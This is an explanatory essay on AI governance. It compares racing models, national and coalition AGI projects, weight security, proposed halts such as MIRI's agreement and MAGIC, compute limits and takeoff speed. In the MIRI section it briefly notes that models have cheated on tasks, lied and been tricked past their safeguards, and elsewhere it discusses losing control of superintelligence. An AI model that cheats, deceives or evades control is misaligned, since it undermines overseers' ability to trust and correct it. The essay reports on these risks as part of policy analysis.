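Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, use a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. It makes these assumptions:

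- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works properly with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

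Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is larger, skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. The stronger team can take some precautions and still win, but if it takes too many, the weaker team will cut its own safety to overtake it. The highest safety level that avoids this is the gap in capability divided by enmity, or 0.3/1 = 0.3. At that level, the weaker team could win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The stronger team therefore wins with a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

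With enmity at 0.5, the stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weaker team could win by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the stronger team win is worth the same amount, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the weaker team gains nothing by taking the risk. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

In most cases, adding teams makes a disaster more likely. So does giving them more information about capabilities. The formulas in the paper give these average risks when enmity is 1:

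| What teams know | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 2 | Five teams, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information is harmful because teams that don't know where they stand all choose the same moderate level of safety, while teams that know the race is close take greater risks. Ignorance is always safest in the model. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of many teams is rarely weak.

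The finding about information isn't a good argument against inspections under a treaty. In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't agree on more safety, whereas inspectors would mainly check whether countries were keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The prospect of an intelligence explosion would raise enmity in the model, because governments have more to fear from a rival's success if the winner might rule the world. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is zero at an enmity of 0.5 and 50% at an enmity of 1. Merely expecting an explosion could therefore make a race more dangerous. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out theft, sabotage and any chance to pause after learning something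 new.

### Would a coalition race less than one country?

A national project could merge the leading American companies, so a coalition of democracies would remove few additional competitors. China would remain the main rival in either case, and only a global project would include it.

A coalition might still race less if it had a longer lead, because it could use part of that lead to pause. According to Forethought's 2024 article on a single Western project, the crucial time to pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence.

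The size of the lead would depend on how China reacted. Suppose that an American project would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 30, and that allied chips, money and engineers would make the project 20% faster:

| Situation | Western project | China | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Coalition, China doesn't react | 20 months | 30 months | 10 months |
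| Coalition, China also becomes 20% faster | 20 months | 25 months | 5 months |
| The same, but the coalition loses 3 months to negotiations | 23 months | 25 months | 2 months |

If both sides speed up by the same percentage, the lead shrinks, because the slower side saves more time. Everyone also has less time to prepare for AGI.

Forethought expects that a merger would lead China to speed up. China might also try to slow the Western project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The United States could provoke the same reactions by merging its companies without allies, so a coalition adds to the risk only to the extent that it alarms China more. It might do so because it would unite more of China's rivals and control more of the chip supply chain. But the allies could also use this control to stop the remaining sales of chip-making equipment to China, which would lengthen their lead without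 bringing AGI any closer.

Bureaucracy would be the hardest drawback for a coalition to avoid. Forethought thinks any centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic and might be less innovative, and that teams inside it could still race one another. Several governments would also have to agree on where to build data centres and which companies to hire. Settling these questions before an intelligence explosion would help.

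A longer lead improves safety only if the project is willing to use it to pause. Forethought points out that pausing could be politically difficult if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China. A coalition set up for the same reason would face the same difficulty. But its smaller members would have less to gain from dominating the world than the United States would, and just as much to lose from a disaster, so they might be more cautious.

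In MacAskill's design, any four founders could stop the project from deploying a model, but they apparently couldn't make it pause training. The founders could change this by letting any four of them suspend training for, say, three months. That would make the coalition more likely to use its lead to work on safety. It would also give China a reason to pressure the four most vulnerable members.

What the project offered outsiders could matter as much as its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when both teams know the gap between them, the stronger team's safety level depends on the weaker team's enmity, not its own enmity. So if a project with a lead of 0.3 offered China enough to reduce China's enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%, even if the West trusted China no more than before. But if China's enmity was already 0.5, a coalition that increased the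 lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but frightened China enough to raise its enmity to 1 would increase the risk from 40% to 60%.

A single country can make offers too. Aschenbrenner proposes sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promising not to use it offensively against them. A coalition's promise might be somewhat more credible if several governments had to agree before breaking it. But if the United States could use the AI without its partners' agreement, China would have little reason to trust the coalition's promise more than an American one.

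Allies could also make the project harder to sabotage. Katzke and Futerman warn that concentrating an AI project for the sake of security makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Half of a coalition's data centres could be outside the United States, so an attacker would have to strike several countries to stop the project. But if the coalition's lead were long enough to convince China that China could no longer win, China would have more reason to sabotage the project.

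### Keeping the weights secret

Any of these leads could disappear if someone stole the model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that quick fixes over a few months were very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

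A single project gives thieves fewer targets. If three companies had similar models and each had an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A merged project would be safer as long as its own chance was lower than that. But a national project would have this advantage over separate companies as well as an international one.

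A coalition would probably have more buildings and staff than a national project, in more countries. Spies could look for the member with the weakest background checks or the employee most open to bribery. However, keeping foreigners out would not be enough to prevent spying. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to the Manhattan Project with the British scientists, but two other spies there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were American. Katzke and Futerman think very strict security could also deter some of the best researchers from joining.

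Forethought expects that a merger would make the weights harder to steal, but that the more important project would attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. It concludes that a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has great resources and an especially strong motive. Governments could also improve security without a merger, by providing it to separate companies or requiring it by law.

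A higher risk of theft could cancel out much of a coalition's longer lead. Suppose theft would reduce a project's lead to zero. A national project with a six-month lead and a 20% chance of theft would then have an expected lead of 4.8 months. A coalition with a ten-month lead and a 50% chance of theft would have an expected lead of 5 months.

Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole an AI that could automate AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions. A coalition could reduce this danger by keeping its most advanced models at one or two well-guarded sites in the United States and letting allied engineers inspect them there. But it would then lose the foreign data centres that are supposed to stop the United States from seizing the project.

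## The argument for stopping first

A longer lead, tighter security or a better voting rule helps only if the project can control the AI it builds. Some researchers think nobody can yet reliably control a superintelligence, and conclude that no company, government or coalition should build one until somebody can. In their view, an international project that raced to superintelligence would still carry the main danger and would change only who was responsible for it.

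The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written by hand, and that nobody can adjust its weights to give it a particular goal. Developers also hadn't solved much easier problems. Users could still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheated on tasks or lied despite developers' efforts to stop them.

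An intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct mistakes. Nobody can predict which training run will produce an AI capable of starting one, so Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before that run instead of reacting to it. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping.

How much the owner matters depends on how likely people are to lose control. Suppose that if they keep control, a national project has a 20% chance of becoming a permanent autocracy and a coalition has a 5% chance. Suppose also that a long halt would remove four fifths of the risk of losing control. The chance of one disaster or the other is then:

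| Who builds it, and when | If the risk of losing control is 10% today | If it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|
| National project, now | 28% | 60% |
| Coalition, now | 14.5% | 52.5% |
| National project, after a halt | 21.6% | 28% |
| Coalition, after a halt | 6.9% | 14.5% |

With these invented numbers, halting does far more good than changing the owner if the risk of losing control is 50%, but less if it is 10%. So the claim that ownership hardly matters depends on that risk being high. A halt followed by a coalition is best in both columns, though the table leaves out the dangers and other downsides of halting.

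### What each strategy needs

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four strategies, using ratings based on their own judgement. Both work at MIRI, which favours a halt. "Lock-in" means the world gets permanently stuck with something bad, such as a global dictatorship.

| Strategy | What it needs in order to work | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
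| Global halt | Countries can detect and stop dangerous AI work, and keep it stopped for as long as safety research takes | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The United States builds safe AI first and turns it into a decisive advantage | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | Defences keep up with AI that anyone can download, and governments stay out | High | High | Medium | Medium |
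| Threat of sabotage | Rivals can see into and disrupt each other's projects, but terrorists can't steal the models | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher list seven things a national project must do: keep its lead, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, convert its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all seven would be about 21%.

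A halt also needs several things to go right, so the same arithmetic counts against it. But if a halt collapsed after five years, the world would be back in a race, perhaps with more secret projects than before, whereas a national project that built misaligned AI might not get a second attempt.

A coalition project isn't one of the four. It would have to do nearly everything on the national project's list, though allies might make a power grab less likely.

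### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead the halt through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. Anyone could train a model using up to 10²² operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the training. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be banned.

Governments would enforce this by gathering AI chips into declared data centres. Outside them, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would have continuous access to the data centres, at first in person, to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

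The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes compliance harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Developers of medium-sized models could use only approved methods. Specialised AI, such as the systems that drive cars, would remain legal.

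Every country would have to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would start with export controls and sanctions against a country that refused to stop, and could escalate to disrupting its project.

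The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong protection against misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and suggest building up to it in stages.

### MAGIC

Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI would set up the international project at the start. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the world's only AGI project. The proposal dates from shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but they didn't.

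MAGIC would hire researchers from all member countries to work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Only MAGIC could train models above a cap, initially 10²⁴ operations. Companies building models below the cap but above a second, lower threshold would first have to show that the models were safe. They might, for example, demonstrate that bypassing a model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti admits that experts don't know how to prove safety in general.

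Governments would also have a kill switch for halting training or withdrawing a model, and would test it regularly. In one suggested drill, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

MAGIC could build more powerful AI once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that this was safe. It is therefore a global project with no competitors and no deadline. Compared with the MIRI agreement, it would have experienced staff ready to resume development. It would also gather the world's best AI and AI researchers in one organisation, which someone might try to steal from or take over. Miotti describes MAGIC's tasks in much more detail than its voting rules, although those rules would determine who controlled the monopoly.

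### How the limits compare with the models of 2026

Both proposals use a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which some well-known models had already exceeded by 2025. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026). Vladimir Nesov gave rough figures for two larger models in a reply to backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

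| Training run or limit | Operations | Multiple of the 10²⁴ ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's assumption) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 300 |
| Threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1,500 |

McCandlish's disclosure seemed like very bad news for treaties that rely on counting operations, because a hidden cluster might need fewer chips than people had assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. He estimated that matching Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the better algorithms of 2026.

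MacAskill's threshold of 10²⁷ operations has a bigger problem than MIRI's. Training most of the year's Claude models took less than a tenth of that, so a company could apparently have trained them outside the coalition project without the coalition's approval.

### Can a compute limit last?

According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁴ a little over four years later. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for proposing to ban research as well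 as large training runs.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

The past rate may already be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict a fixed set of code. The models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of the speedup, so it doesn't show that algorithms are improving seven times faster.

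Governments could limit this error measure, called pretraining loss, instead of limiting operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on levels of loss and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their AI well enough. A better algorithm wouldn't get around such a limit, because the improvement would show up in the loss. However, Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Measuring loss also wouldn't help find a developer who kept a model secret.

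AI that already exists is a harder problem for the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train, and that this would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Under the draft, a declared data centre could run thousands of copies of a 2026 model. Some could be looking for better algorithms, and an inspector might find it hard to distinguish that work from ordinary programming.

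### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

Small hidden clusters would be slow. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. But a government that could hide 100 such clusters and link them efficiently would reach 10²⁴ in 18 days.

Declared chips also need good accounting. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow down by giving more of their chips to customers and fewer to research on new abilities. In one example, this research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their accounting would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

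That may be good enough for a slowdown but not for a halt. If a company with a million H100s could misreport 6% of its computing power, it could hide 60,000 chips. Those could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 hours and one of 10²⁶ in 48 days. A halt therefore needs inspectors who can recognise a forbidden run, as well as roughly accurate accounts of computing power.

### Who would hold the power?

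Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the current path is worse because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research, and they suggest keeping the new powers narrow and sharing them between countries.

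This is a good answer to someone who prefers the current race, but it doesn't show that a halt would be safer in this respect than a well-designed coalition. The executive council would begin with two governments, one of them authoritarian, and smaller countries would have little influence over either.

Under the draft, the enforcers would also keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country could leave the agreement and quickly start training a superintelligence. The United States or China could do this with a large head start over everyone else. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, which would give others time to react.

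### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it would lead to more deaths. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A ten-year halt would then lead to 300 million more deaths. If the halt lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, it would save 400 million of today's eight billion people on average, so it would be worthwhile. A twenty-year halt would lead to 600 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk by at least 7.5 percentage points to make up for them. Anyone who also counts future generations should accept a much longer halt, as long as people eventually build the AI safely.

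Waiting is also less useful if safety researchers can't make progress without better AI, which is why MacAskill would rather save the pause until AI can do most of the safety work. Scher and colleagues think this is a gamble, because early AGI may be too weak to solve the safety problem and anything stronger may be too dangerous to trust with it. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last longer if necessary.

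### The calls for a ban in 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. The department would also have to seek international bans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

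In Britain, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a similar bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The letter, which ControlAI published, also asks Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government opposes the bill. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning.

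Governments have mostly asked for less. At the United Nations that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the response from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asks every country to halt work on the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that improves itself. This is close to MacAskill's idea of restricting only the most dangerous training, but without an exemption for an international project.

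### A halt and a coalition

Supporters of a halt and of a coalition both want governments to be able to stop AI development. Barnett and Scher call the laws, institutions and technology this requires an "Off Switch", and argue that even people who see no need to halt now should want it. A coalition would need much of this too, including chip records, inspectors and a tested way to shut down data centres.

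MacAskill and MIRI disagree about when to stop and whom to include. MacAskill's coalition would train larger models than anyone else and pause near the end, using its lead over China. MIRI's agreement would halt development much earlier and include China from the start, so nobody would need a lead. If the halt succeeded, governments would still have to decide who should own the globally monitored project that might follow, but they would have years to negotiate instead of months.

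Forming the coalition first could make it harder to agree on a halt later. China would have seen its rivals pool their chips and engineers, and might suspect that they wanted a halt only to protect their lead. The coalition could pause alone, but Chinese developers would continue and might catch up in about six months, judging by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

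## How takeoff speed changes the comparison

Takeoff speed determines how valuable a lead is, and the type of intelligence explosion affects who can influence its course.

### Three kinds of explosion

The software loop is the fastest of the three feedback loops described earlier, since training a new frontier model takes only about three months. A new chip design takes many months to have much effect, because factories have to adopt it and then make many chips. Building new factories takes even longer. These delays could shrink during an intelligence explosion as AI found faster ways to do each step.

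AI would probably still be improving software when it began to design chips, so each new loop would add to the earlier ones. Forethought therefore expects an explosion to involve software alone, software and chip technology together, or all three loops. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how likely each kind is to accelerate once AI does all the relevant work. The table combines their estimates with Forethought's views on how far each explosion could go and who would control it.

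| What drives the explosion | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible growth in effective compute | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (months) | 50% | 10¹² times | The owners of the most chips and best algorithms, possibly one country or company |
| Software and chip technology | Making new chips (many months) | 75% | 10¹⁸ times | The United States and chip-making allies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
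| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories (years) | 90% | 10²³ times | Many industrial states, including China and the Gulf states |

All these numbers are very rough. The percentages leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow AI down, so the real chances are lower. All three loops could also be weaker than expected, because smarter AI won't speed any of them up very much if human researchers are already held back mainly by things other than intelligence.

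The differences in the last column affect what a coalition could offer its members. In a software explosion, the United States could probably go ahead alone, so its allies would depend on whatever rights a treaty gave them. If AI progress also required better chips, the allies would have bargaining power even without a treaty. If it required many new factories, a coalition of democracies might lack the country best able to build them. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries could have an advantage here because they face fewer regulatory obstacles and can expand their industry quickly.

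### When progress speeds up

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies of the AI. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes four, the doubling again takes two months, and the pace stays the same.

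The usual measure of this is *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles software, so progress accelerates. Human population growth accelerated in a similar way. Going from 200 million to 400 million people took about 1,100 years, while going from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took only 40, partly because more people came up with more ways to grow food.

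In the simplest model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.89 times as long if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.19 times if *r* is 0.8.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a version in which the pace changes more gradually. In its median case, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of research by only 23%, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. Each doubling of software then takes about 0.97 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.2, and 1.05 times as long if *r* is 0.8.

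Suppose the first doubling takes a month and *r* never changes. The two models then give these times:

| Improvement in software | Simplest model, *r* = 1.2 | Simplest model, *r* = 0.8 | Gentler model, *r* = 1.2 | Gentler model, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 6 months | 25 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 1,000,000 times | 8 months | 14 years | 15 months | 34 months |

In the gentler model, the first thousandfold improvement arrives only four months sooner if progress accelerates than if it doesn't. The takeoff could therefore be too fast for governments even if *r* were below 1, as long as AI sped up research enough at the start.

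Nobody can yet measure *r* for AI that does all the research. Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing. They lower it again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that come with ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because many other easy discoveries will be gone by the time AI can take over the research. Because the result is so uncertain, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

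### How large a software explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that the company gets no more chips and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or make it safer. Each simulation draws four numbers at random:

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
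|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Progress possible before software reaches its limits, in years at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based partly on answers from five AI researchers, which imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast. A simple economic model gives a figure of 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI will probably already have made some of the easiest improvements.

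By one estimate, there is about a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into one year. The chances of fitting those amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%, respectively.

The 60% figure doesn't require much acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software and extra computing power have each produced half of recent AI progress. If software improved eight times as fast but computing power stopped growing, AI would progress four times as fast, and three years of progress would take nine months. To fit ten years of progress into one, software would have to improve twenty times as fast on average.

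The model also has *r* fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With the median values, *r* drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, so most of the progress happens while the explosion is slowing down.

When Davidson and Houlden instead assumed that AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and adjusted *r* and the distance to the limits to match, their estimated chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to about 30%. They call the whole analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

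The biggest doubt is whether a fixed number of chips would be enough. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in the past the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. AI could also waste less compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts and ending it as soon as the important results are in. Training time is another obstacle, but a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a two-month run could take a third as long and still use ten times the effective compute.

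These answers show only how an explosion could get around the shortage. Davidson and Houlden also assume in their model that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If some discoveries require large experiments, millions of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

### What a three-month lead is worth

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a project three months ahead of a rival on the same path would have about 1.8 times as much of it (10^0.25). At three times the pace, the same three-month lead would give it about 5.6 times as much (10^0.75), and at ten times the pace, about 316 times as much (10^2.5).

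| Pace of progress | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Three times as fast | 1.8 times | 5.6 times | 32 times |
| Ten times as fast | 6.8 times | 316 times | 100,000 times |

Forethought's estimates imply that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released about three years apart, was a factor of roughly 1,000. On that scale, a factor of 1.8 is a twelfth of a step, 5.6 is a quarter, and 316 is five sixths. So even at ten times the recent pace, a project three months behind would trail by less than one such step. That gap might still be decisive if the leader's AI were already better than people at hacking, strategy and weapons research.

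The calculation leaves out theft, which could close the gap overnight. It also assumes that the rival speeds up just as the leader did, three months later. A rival with fewer chips would fall further behind. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, a project with half the chips and equally good software would improve its software only about two thirds as fast. But a rival could catch up by copying the leader's discoveries or training on the answers of the leader's model.

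The lead might also be temporary. If the leader's software reached its limits, a rival on the same path would reach them three months later. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use those months to obtain more chips, stop its rival or gain some other lasting advantage. Better AI wouldn't automatically give the leader more power, since new weapons have to be built and tested. Shulman and Armstrong's argument about disarming a nuclear state depends on turning better AI into working weapons.

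### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

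The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many AI tests into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning as a result. METR says even the people who saw the evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it.

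The report has already changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that Anthropic is progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Before the report, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

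Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on METR's report, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. These forecasts all rely heavily on the METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

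An estimate by Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, helps show what a 1.7-fold acceleration would require. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that, if the code is as good as before and standard economic assumptions hold, coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, though some colleagues disagree.

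In Davidson and Houlden's median case, researchers who work twice as fast improve software only 1.4 times as fast, because they still have the same chips. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress is then 1.2 times as fast. Researchers would have to work almost six times as fast to reach METR's estimate of 1.7. That seems like a large speedup from AI that still needs human help, so the estimate may be too high.

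However, software may matter more than the model assumes. If better algorithms accounted for four fifths of recent progress, researchers would have to work only about 3.5 times as fast, and a software explosion would be more powerful. Outsiders can't easily tell how much algorithms contributed because, as Kaplan notes, companies rarely publish data such as how their pretraining loss has changed over time.

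In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This is an executive's opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests that the speed-up isn't limited to Anthropic.

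Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more sceptical. According to Forethought, he and a co-author doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. A tenfold gain equals about a year of AI progress at the recent pace, so it would be unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage by itself.

The evidence for a substantial speed-up is fairly good, at least at Anthropic, but we can learn little about *r* from it, because one unusually fast year isn't enough to tell whether the next improvements will be harder to find. The evidence may also become harder to collect, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

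### How close the rivals are

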